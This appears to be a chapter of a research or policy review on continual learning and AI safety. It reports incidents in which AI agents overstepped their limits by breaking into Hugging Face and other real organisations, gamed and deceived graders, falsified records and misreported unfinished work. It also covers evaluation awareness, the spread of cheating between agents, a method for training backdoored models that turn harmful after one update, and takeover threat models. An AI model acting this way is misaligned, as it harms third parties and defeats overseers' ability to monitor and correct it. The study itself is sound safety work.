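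xAI blamed a software update that it described as independent of the language model. In the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI said that instructions to follow the tone and context of a user's post had led Grok to reinforce views already in the thread, including hate speech. On this account, Grok copied the text around it because its instructions told it to, and deleting those instructions solved the problem.

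Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, doubted this. He said in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely explanation than an instruction. If so, xAI's developers caused the behaviour, and it is not an example of spread after release. xAI has published too little about Grok's training for outsiders to tell which explanation is right.

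Better evidence of spread came a week later, after xAI had introduced a new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the viral posts about "MechaHitler" and gave that name as its answer, according to the company's explanation, which Willison quotes. The earlier model's output had thus affected its successor, which had different weights, through public text. But Grok 4 had only looked up a name, and xAI's remedy was to change the instructions again. Nothing suggests that either model was trying to influence the other.

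### Whether weak planning or a stable character will prevent it

One reply to Mallen is that current models plan too poorly to spread an aim without people noticing. Anthropic made this argument in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. Mallen reviewed reports from five companies, and only this one discussed spread after release. Anthropic wrote that bypassing its monitoring seemed "beyond the level of carefulness and strategic competence" the model usually showed. Mallen largely agreed but expected models to overcome this limit soon, because they were already showing signs of being able to start unauthorised copies of themselves inside a company. Such a copy might then alter other copies' memory files or instructions. The absence of incidents so far is also weak reassurance if each new model is more capable than the last, or if misaligned agents try only when they have a good chance of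 success.

The reply also applies only to deliberate spread. Vaid's agents passed on cheating without planning to, and a hidden bias can spread in the same way. But so far only habits and preferences have spread like this, and Mallen expects that any serious misbehaviour it caused in current models would probably be noticeable.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* objected that long-term aims would lose out to habits with quick benefits. A shortcut that brings a benefit within a day can go through about 180 rounds of selection in six months, while an aim that brings one only after six months goes through a single round. The commenter therefore expected sloppy work and cheating to spread before any desire for power, and Vaid's results fit that prediction.

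A reply in the same discussion argued that deployment differs from training because an agent's work has lasting effects. An agent that will return to a project tomorrow has a reason to protect its current aims from being trained away, whereas little it does in a training exercise matters afterwards. The point about motive is fair, but it doesn't explain how a slow aim would survive competition from faster ones.

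The same commenter doubted that any text memory could turn a current model into a schemer while its weights stayed fixed. The planted-aim experiments partly contradict this, since a search found text that led Gemini 3 Flash agents to pursue AI supremacy. However, most of what those agents did was loud and theatrical rather than patiently deceptive.

The other hope is that character training, which teaches a model a consistent set of values and manners, will hold up under later learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives a cautiously optimistic assessment and suggests that companies could add a little character training every day before releasing a model with updated weights. Some evidence is encouraging. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the experiments with planted instructions,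 Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted the instructions from its own files and warned the other agent.

But resistance in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another. GPT-5.4 rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, yet it was about as likely as Claude Haiku 4.5 to pass on planted actions. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All these models had fixed weights, so the experiments can't show whether a model's character would survive months of training on the job.

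## Why tests before release do not cover the system in use

A company that plans to let an agent manage its accounts wants to know how the agent will behave after six months of use. Most of the available evidence comes from tests that the developer or an outside evaluator ran before release, and those results may not hold in use. There may be too few tests to catch rare failures, and the agent is tested without the memory it builds up during use. The model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, and the system may change after testing. Running more tests of the same kind helps only with rare failures.

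### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose a developer gives an agent 10,000 test tasks and it does nothing harmful in any of them. If every task carries the same chance p of a harmful action, and the tasks are independent, then

chance of no failures in 10,000 tests = (1 − p)^10,000

The chance of a clean result falls to 5 per cent when the failure rate p is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate a clean result would be even less likely, so the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no more than 3 in 10,000. That still allows about 300 failures in a million uses. If each use is a single action, the invoice agent, at 2,000 actions an hour, would reach a million uses in about three weeks.

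If no test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million would therefore take about 3 million tests without a failure. If each test took an hour, one copy of the agent would need more than 340 years. Developers can run many copies at once, but they have to pay for them all and check what each one did.

Tests of ordinary size also tend to miss rare failures. If a system fails on average once in 100,000 uses, 10,000 tests have less than a 10 per cent chance of finding a failure, while a million uses would produce about ten. How much those ten matter depends on what each failure does, which could range from sending a badly worded email to deleting a customer database.

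The calculation assumes that the test tasks come from the same mix as the real ones and that the judge notices every failure. If the judge misses one failure in five, the limit rises to about 3.7 in 10,000. Testers also rarely sample tasks at random. They try to provoke failures with trick questions and staged temptations, which finds failures much faster than random sampling, but a clean result doesn't convert into a failure rate. This kind of testing can also miss serious problems. After Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its auditing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

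### Months of memory

Automated auditing tools can test a model in thousands of scenarios, which works well when the model starts each one fresh. An agent with memory starts from whatever it has saved, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that this could be months of experience.

Imagine that in February the invoice agent holds back a payment to confirm a supplier's new bank details, and the supplier complains about the delay. The agent notes that this supplier dislikes having its details checked. In April the clerk thanks the agent for paying promptly, and the agent extends the note to all regular suppliers. In June a fraudster writes in the name of a regular supplier, gives new bank details, and gets paid. A tester could easily write the June email, but the agent would fail the test only if the tester had also thought to include the events of February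 and April, which didn't look like security problems.

The number of possible histories grows very quickly with the number of events. If each of 30 events may or may not leave a note, there are 2^30 possible memories, more than a billion. Most of the differences between them won't affect a given task, but the tester can't know in advance which ones will.

Developers could test an agent with artificial memories of a realistic length, written by a model. The essay accepts that this may be possible, but follows Alex Mallen in arguing that it is much harder to imitate the chains of cause and effect that form in real use, where each entry depends on what the agent did because of earlier ones. Artificial memories would also make every audit more expensive. The essay expects some companies to test without memory instead and hope the results are close enough. It is cautiously optimistic that such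 tests will be good enough for agents that store what they learn as a limited amount of text.

The experiments on learning from memory give mixed support for that optimism. In the browsing agents, harmful behaviour rose early and then levelled off, so a rehearsal of a few hundred tasks might catch most of the effect. But the simulated customer service agent behaved steadily for 60 rounds before it suddenly got worse, so a rehearsal of 50 rounds would have missed the change.

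### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. It matters if the model then behaves differently, as a driver might during a driving test.

The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on tests it ran on models before release. In 96 per cent of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working out what to do.

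Considering the possibility of a test is not the same as believing in it, and a model that believes in it may still act as it always does. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude asks for exactly that consistency. The danger lies in the gap between two failure rates:

measured rate = share of runs with suspicion × rate when suspicious + share without × rate otherwise

Suppose an agent does something harmful in 0.1 per cent of the runs where it suspects a test and in 2 per cent of the others. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs, the evaluator measures a failure rate of about 0.18 per cent. If it suspects a test in only 10 per cent of runs after release, the failure rate in use is 1.81 per cent, about ten times as high. Running more of the same tests would make the 0.18 per cent estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the rate in use.

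Nobody has published the two rates for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), examines what the company did report. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored how much awareness of a test had shaped the model's behaviour. Awareness was linked to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But the company gave little indication of whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

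Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested offer more direct evidence. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that, in work at the evaluation company Apollo Research, removing this awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common and adding it made such behaviour rarer. If newer models react the same way, tests make them look safer than they are.

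Newer Claude models behaved better in testing than Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both found to be the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, in which case users should see the improvement too, or they may have recognised that they were being evaluated.

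Evaluators can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites results for Claude Opus 4.6, which identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72 per cent of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11 per cent of interactions. Models can also do more of their thinking without writing it down. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, whereas earlier models had managed only problems worth about six minutes. Apollo Research (2026) therefore argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals, so that they can detect unspoken awareness and test what happens when they alter it.

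An agent that keeps learning after deployment would probably get better at telling tests apart from real work, because it would have months of real work to compare them with.

### The coding assistant whose evaluation expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate what happens when a system changes after its tests. Before release, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. Those findings would hold for a frozen model until the next version, but CodeBot's weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

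The evaluation could go out of date in several ways over six months. For example, CodeBot could become better at exploiting vulnerabilities through discussing them with security researchers doing legitimate work. The finding that it gives limited help would then be wrong, even though nobody had misused the system.

CodeBot's refusals could weaken as well. Some users object when it refuses, saying they are testing their own company's defences, and most are telling the truth. Suppose 98 out of every 100 are. If CodeBot gives way, all 100 are satisfied, including the two who wanted malware for an attack, and the feedback from those two looks the same as the rest. A system that learns from user satisfaction will give way more and more easily.

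CodeBot might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of evaluators and answer them more carefully than everyday requests. Repeating the original evaluation could then give the same result even though ordinary users now get malware. Testing more often has a similar drawback, because a system that learns from its interactions can learn from its tests and may get better at passing them without getting safer.

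CodeBot is hypothetical, and continual learning at scale in leading models is probably still fairly far off, according to the Oxford article. The nearest real product, Cursor's Composer, goes through tests before each release, but they have to fit into its five-hour cycle, which leaves no time for a month-long investigation by outside experts.

The article applies its argument only to changes in weights, since text is easier to correct, but a change in either can make an evaluation out of date. The coding agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent even though its weights were the same in both tests.

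### Why questions cannot certify the next version

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, proved that an evaluator who questions a model before release cannot establish whether it will stay safe when it learns, however many questions they ask.

The proof starts with a list of forbidden pairs, each a question and an answer the model must not give to it, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and a working set of instructions. A model is aligned, in the paper's sense, if it produces none of these pairs. It is robust to a given set of training data if it still produces none after one gradient step of any size on that data.

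Bakman and colleagues showed that, apart from some special cases, for any list of forbidden answers and any training data, there can be two models that answer every possible question identically before being updated on that data. After the update, one stays aligned and the other gives a forbidden answer. An evaluator who sees only the answers from before the update must give both models the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

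A model with two weights shows how this can happen. It multiplies its input by both of them:

f(x) = w2 × w1 × x

In model A, both weights are 1. In model B, w1 is 10 and w2 is 0.1. Both pairs multiply to 1, so both models return their input, and no test of their outputs can distinguish them. Both models then take one gradient step with step size 0.1 on one example with input 1 and correct output 2, with half the squared error as the loss. Each model outputs 1, which is 1 too low, so the slope for each weight is −1 times the other weight.

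| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before (w1, w2) | 1, 1 | 10, 0.1 |
| Output before | 1 | 1 |
| Slopes (w1, w2) | −1, −1 | −0.1, −10 |
| Weights after (w1, w2) | 1.1, 1.1 | 10.01, 1.1 |
| Output after | 1.21 | 11.01 |

Model A's output moves slightly closer to 2, while model B's goes far past it. In model B, the large w1 makes the slope for w2 steep, so w2 rises from 0.1 to 1.1, and w1 then multiplies the result by about 10. Someone who knew the update in advance could set the weights to produce a particular wrong answer. With w1 at about 6.3 and w2 at about 0.16, the model would still return its input before the update but would output about 5 afterwards.

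In the full proof, the builder does the same to the last layer of a network. The builder splits the layer in two and inserts a matrix, a grid of numbers, into one part and the matrix's inverse into the other. The two cancel out when the network answers a question, but not in the gradient step. As long as there are at least two units between the parts, the builder can choose the matrix so that a step on harmless data makes the network give a chosen forbidden answer to an unrelated question. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers a builder can hide in a model this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden units.

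The special cases are mostly coincidences in the numbers and updates that teach the model nothing because it already gets every example right. More importantly, the theorem applies only to an evaluator who is limited to questioning the model before the update. In the toy case, an evaluator who could read the weights would notice the 10 and the 0.1, and one who applied the update to a copy and then questioned the copy would get 11.01. The theorem also doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a model like B.

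### Models built to fail after one update

To find out whether real language models could behave like this, Bakman and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, to do so. The training rewarded each model for giving safe answers with its current weights and harmful answers after one simulated gradient step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

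The researchers then applied a real gradient step and measured safety on AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions kept out of training. They also tried the step with other harmless data, including Dolly (another collection of instructions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The table gives the share of safe answers.

| Model | Before update | Same Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly | Mathematics |
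|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.975 |
| Fragile Llama | 0.954 | 0.085 | 0.094 | 0.223 | 0.923 |
| Ordinary Mistral | 0.852 | 0.809 | 0.851 | 0.788 | 0.786 |
| Fragile Mistral | 0.948 | 0.044 | 0.232 | 0.080 | 0.853 |

Before the update, the fragile Llama looked almost as safe as the ordinary Llama, and the fragile Mistral looked safer than the ordinary Mistral. After one step on the Alpaca examples, the fragile Llama's score fell from 0.954 to 0.085. The same method worked for other kinds of behaviour. A Llama trained to become dishonest fell from 55 to 6 per cent correct on trivia questions, and one trained to hide private facts about invented authors went from revealing none of them to revealing all of them.

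The ordinary Llama's score hardly changed, and the ordinary Mistral's fell from 0.852 to as low as 0.786 but did not collapse. Mathematics data barely triggered the effect in the fragile Llama, and it left the fragile Mistral's score about where the ordinary Mistral's had started. The method also needed a large enough step. With a step ten times smaller, it did not produce a working trap. The resulting Llama gave safe answers to only about half of AdvBench before the update, and the update changed almost nothing.

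These results are therefore evidence about sabotage more than about ordinary learning. A company might download an open model, test it thoroughly, and then fine-tune it on its own customer letters without knowing that someone had prepared it to fail once fine-tuned. Bakman and colleagues say they don't know whether such extreme fragility ever arises by itself, though they think milder forms may. They cite a study by Xie and colleagues, in which training a model too hard on as few as ten harmless examples could break down its refusals.

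The fragile language models also fell short of the theorem because their answers before the update were similar, but not identical, to those of the ordinary models. A broad enough test might have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues reply that a builder can make a model pass any fixed benchmark by adding its questions to the training. This works only if the builder knows the questions, so evaluators have good reason to keep some of them secret. But secrecy isn't a complete defence, because the fragile models passed AdvBench without training on it.

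The stability of the ordinary models is only mildly reassuring for a system that learns continually, because the experiment applied a single gradient step, and an agent that learns for months would take thousands.

### Frozen systems become unsafe too

Even if developers respond to these problems by freezing a system as soon as it passes its tests, the world around it keeps changing. This is the main reason *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* argues that agents should keep learning.

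The paper describes four kinds of change. An agent alters its own surroundings, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like. Conditions also change for other reasons, such as worn parts or a new season. People revise what they want from the agent, for example when a new safety law comes in. Finally, the agent meets situations that its training did not cover, including rare disasters that it may treat as impossible. A limit of 3 failures in 10,000 applies only to the mix of tasks that the developer sampled, and each of these changes can raise the failure rate above it even if the system's weights and memory never change.

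A simulation called Rusting Pendulum isolates the effect of wear. An agent has to swing a hinged rod upright and keep it there by applying a turning force. Friction at the hinge grows throughout a run of 250,000 steps, so the agent needs more and more force. The researchers let one agent keep learning, saved a copy of it every 30,000 steps, and ran the copies without further learning. The later copies did as well as the learner when the hinge didn't rust, but when it did, the copies got worse as friction rose beyond what they had learned to handle, while the learner kept the rod up. The researchers saw the same pattern across 30 runs.

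In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system for matching drivers with passengers that kept learning from the results of its matches. Drivers completed millions of additional rides a year, and annual revenue rose by more than $30 million. Lyft's engineers acknowledged that it is hard to trust an algorithm that can update itself. Before the worldwide launch, they alternated between the old and new systems in live operation and compared the results.

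In both cases the feedback measured nearly what people wanted. A rod is either upright or not, and a bad match wastes a few minutes of a driver's and a passenger's time. The paper limits its argument to situations like these, where a trustworthy reward signal exists. It also accepts that some systems have nothing left to learn, such as a draughts program that plays perfectly. An office agent's feedback is much less reliable, because it includes approvals from tired clerks and ratings from customers who like unjustified refunds. Learning from that feedback could keep the agent up to date but make it less safe.

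Fixed defences also become less safe because attackers keep searching for wordings that get past them. Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), extended Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to this problem in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026). Gödel showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev proved that any program that checks prompts against a policy likewise cannot verify some truths, and concluded that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. NIST presents the result as a reason to keep searching for new attacks, update guardrails against them, and prepare for quick recovery when one succeeds.

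The proof supports less than that conclusion claims. It doesn't show how to find a successful prompt, or how rare or hard to produce such prompts are, and it concerns prompts rather than systems that learn. The unverifiable truth Vassilev constructs is about how long a program must be to produce a given prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop every attack, so the conclusion about practical filters also rests on Vassilev's less formal argument that a request can be disguised in endless ways.

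NIST's advice still makes sense without the proof, because attackers keep finding new wordings. But following that advice doesn't require the agent to learn from its own work. Security staff can write a new rule, test it and add it to the filter without changing the model.

The case for continual learning is stronger when the world changes faster than people can respond. The paper objects that ordinary retraining depends on people noticing a problem and deciding what to do about it, and proposes letting the agent choose when and how to update. That would be useful for a robot exploring another planet, where nobody knows the conditions in advance and help is far away. In an accounts department, the same independence would let the agent change its payment checks before anyone had tested the new ones.

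### What tests before release still establish

Failing a test is solid evidence even when passing is not. If an agent deletes a customer's files in a realistic exercise, its developers know that this can happen and can hold back the release. Similarly, if a model writes working malware in a test, they know it has the ability. They learn much less if it doesn't, because the model may have concealed the ability or may acquire it later.

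Tests before release are very good at finding common problems. If an agent fails in 1 out of every 1,000 tasks, 10,000 independent tests are almost certain to reveal the problem, provided that the agent behaves normally during them. The results are also needed to measure how far a system has drifted since release.

Before release, developers can also test how learning changes a system. They can give a copy some weeks of simulated work, or apply the kind of update they plan to use, and then repeat the safety tests on the updated copy. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because the evaluator questions the copy after the update. But these tests cover only the updates that developers try, and the fragile Llama would have looked safe to anyone who had tried updating it only on mathematics problems.

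The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that evaluation before release remains necessary but can no longer be the main means of control. It recommends shifting the emphasis to gradual release, live monitoring, incident handling and renewed authorisation.

Test results are most likely to remain valid after release when they concern limits outside the part of the system that learns. For example, if the invoice agent has no credentials for sending money, a tester can confirm before release that its transfers fail. The transfers will keep failing whatever the agent learns, unless it obtains credentials.

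## What autonomous agents have done outside their limits, and how that could become catastrophic

In 2026, agents obtained access that nobody had given them and used it against real organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported such cases, all from tests of hacking ability. In another case, researchers gave agents memory and wide permissions and then tried to make them misbehave. None of these agents was serving ordinary customers or had weights that changed while it worked, so the cases are mainly evidence about autonomy rather than learning.

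### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI measures its models' hacking ability with a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back hidden text as proof. In July 2026 the company launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment. The agents could install software from an internal store but had no permission to use the internet or contact each other.

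About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which draws on six days of work at OpenAI. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the later attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

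Most of the agents on the message board were stuck. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. The agents soon worked out the hidden text by other means, but they expected a grader to read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained that way. Hundreds of them therefore cooperated on ways to deceive the grader. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but could help the others. OpenAI had not set up any such grader, so the agents could have passed by handing in the text.

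On 11 July the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, hoping to find clues about the grader. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 per cent of those that had already spent at least four hours on the board. They ran commands in 41 of the company's server programs and downloaded four private collections of code. Within 13 hours of getting into the first server program, they had administrator-level control in several parts of the company's infrastructure. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but they joined anyway because they expected it to help with cheating and because they tended to help their peers.

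Most of the attackers stopped early on 12 July, when a large group of runs ended at once for reasons that METR could not determine. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI started investigating on 19 July because of an alert about its own research systems, which agents had also attacked. It did not connect the Hugging Face break-in with its own agents until the next day, nine days after that break-in began. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had overlooked.

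Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. In May, an internal team saw agents using a message board. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later, the agents overloaded the software store and took it down. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store, so they rebuilt it, which also erased the agents' messages. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

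### Claude and the real internet

Nine days after OpenAI announced its involvement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August the company found a fourth incident, dating from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic found all four by searching old records rather than by monitoring the runs as they happened. A later search of 481 million records found no other case as serious.

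The incidents involved seven runs of between 10 and 34 hours, each by a single copy of Claude. The prompts described a fictional target and stated that Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access. The prompts did not specify which systems were off limits.

During a test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

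An internal research model also broke into other people's accounts but stopped after identifying the accounts as real. It may have stopped only by chance, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

Claude Mythos 5's behavior was the most worrying. It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used what it gained to enter a security company's database. It wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran the test with stronger signs that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged that it might do harm but carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

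Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had apparently believed they were in an exercise. In September it revised that view, concluding that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It found no aims beyond the assigned tasks, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what they had done.

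### The UK government's test runs

AISI gave agents internet access so they could download tools for a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

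Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35, or 3 per cent. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts for others to reuse, and later agents found and used them. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort.

That agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm but wrote that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

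The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended every run within an hour. Some prompts had wrongly implied that the exercise had no solution within the rules, which probably encouraged the agents to look for one outside them. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed.

### Six agents with memory

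For two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers tried to mislead six agents that had their own email accounts, a shared chat server and lasting memory. The agents ran on OpenClaw, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, an open model. They could run any command and edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven cases in which something went wrong.

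In the first case, a researcher who was not the owner of an agent called Ash asked it to keep a fictional password secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it disabled its whole email program after she approved the idea twice. It then reported that it had reset the account, without properly checking that the secret was gone. In other cases, agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information or passed unsafe practices to one another, and several reported finishing jobs they had not finished.

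The researchers noticed these failures because they were looking for them, and ending the study limited the damage. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures were possible, so they give no failure rates. They also went against OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent. The agents took surprisingly little initiative. They could schedule work for themselves but rarely did, and they often asked for instructions even when told to act independently.

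### How much of this was adaptation

All four cases involved models with fixed weights, but in three of them something outlasted the individual task.

| Case | Weights during the activity | What later tasks or agents could use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unchanged | A shared message board and files left in OpenAI's systems |
| Anthropic | Unchanged | Nothing |
| AISI | Unchanged | Public messages and accounts left by an earlier agent |
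| Agents of Chaos | Unchanged | Each agent's memory and instruction files |

Anthropic's incidents are therefore failures of autonomy alone. At OpenAI, the notes helped agents do things together that they probably could not have done separately. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, agents could have carried a bad lesson from one day to the next, but the email case needed no memory beyond the conversation.

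Earlier changes to the research model's weights, made during training, probably contributed to the attack. In one training task, an agent was rewarded after it reached a hidden program that it was meant to recreate and copied it. OpenAI found that agents probed outside the permitted environment more often over the course of one of the training runs that produced the model. During that run, agents also shared increasingly serious material with one another. The model was in training while the earlier message board existed, so deleting the messages in July could not remove what it had already learned.

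A system that keeps learning after deployment could learn to carry out break-ins in the same way, but without a planned training process like the one OpenAI's staff were able to stop. No such case has been recorded in a deployed agent so far.

### What tests without safeguards can show

In all three sets of hacking tests, the testers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to find out the most a model could do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says this was deliberate in both Anthropic's and AISI's tests. The tests therefore can't show how often a released product would do the same.

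In later OpenAI experiments, the standard instructions and software of its products could make break-ins more than 100 times rarer. Anthropic found that the filters on a released model would have blocked its three main incidents, and that the automated check in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. However, another Anthropic monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the model's surroundings were simulated.

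Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a system in wide use. If 5 per cent of agents without safeguards break out when they face an impossible task, safeguards that cut the rate a hundredfold would lower it to 0.05 per cent, which still means 500 break-outs in a million such tasks.

The agents had also been told to hack something, which most agents never are, but that explains only some of their behaviour. In May, one of OpenAI's agents tried to break out of its environment during training because it could not open the files it needed to fill in a spreadsheet. Another left the first note on the message board because it was missing a scientific data file, and agents doing ordinary office work often run into missing files too.

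An agent without safeguards is also dangerous in a laboratory. The most capable models run there first, often with weaker filters than customers get and close to valuable systems. An OpenAI test led to a real break-in at Hugging Face.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took such an action only after stating that they were in a simulation, which this time was true, so it is hard to tell how they would behave outside one.

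### From a local failure to a catastrophe

A catastrophe here means deaths on a very large scale or an irreversible loss of human control. For an agent's failure to become one, the agent would need a harmful aim, or would have to pursue an ordinary task with no regard for the damage. It would also need access to critical systems and would have to survive attempts to remove it. It would probably have to spread to other agents or computers too, and people would have to fail to stop it.

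| Link | What has happened | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim or recklessness | Agents attacked real organisations to complete a test | A deployed agent with a lasting harmful aim of its own |
| Wide access | Agents took administrator-level control at Hugging Face and in OpenAI's research systems | Control of power grids, weapons or governments |
| Persistence | A different OpenAI model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain control | An agent that keeps its model running after its operators shut it down |
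| Spread | Three hours after the main message board's first message, 53 agents had posted there | A harmful aim that spreads through released products |
| Failure to stop it | OpenAI took nine days to recognise its agents' attack, and one Claude incident went unnoticed for months | A system that people find and still cannot stop |

Agents have also copied cheating from one another in controlled experiments, so OpenAI's case is not the only evidence that it can spread. There is much less evidence of agents having a lasting harmful aim. The agent that had organised much of the cheating at OpenAI sent others to search Hugging Face for a connection to its own task. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, although its run ended soon afterwards. Such recklessness can do serious damage, but it may stop when the damage no longer helps with the task, whereas an agent that wanted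 to keep its access for its own sake would have had a reason to stay.

An agent with an endless task might have a reason to stay in operation and gain more access, even if it has no other goal. For example, if a company tells an agent to keep raising a score indefinitely, both could always help it raise the score further.

Whether the whole chain is likely depends a great deal on how its links are related. If each of the five had a 50 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be

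0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 3 per cent

But suppose the first link makes the others much more likely, so that each later link has a 90 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is then

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 33 per cent

These figures are only an illustration. The links are likely to be somewhat connected, because skill at hacking helps with nearly all of them. At OpenAI, that skill gave the agents access to outside systems and a way to falsify the record of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7 per cent of the records it examined. All of them were small trials aimed at the automated grader rather than at people.

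Early failures can also make later steps toward catastrophe less likely, because they prompt people to act. OpenAI now monitors far more of its research runs and says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. Early failures help in this way only if people can see them and have enough time to fix the problems.

### Christiano's warning

In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano said there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI, helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, and joined the board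 of OpenAI's parent foundation in September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosts the Toronto lectures, gave a similarly grim warning, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026).

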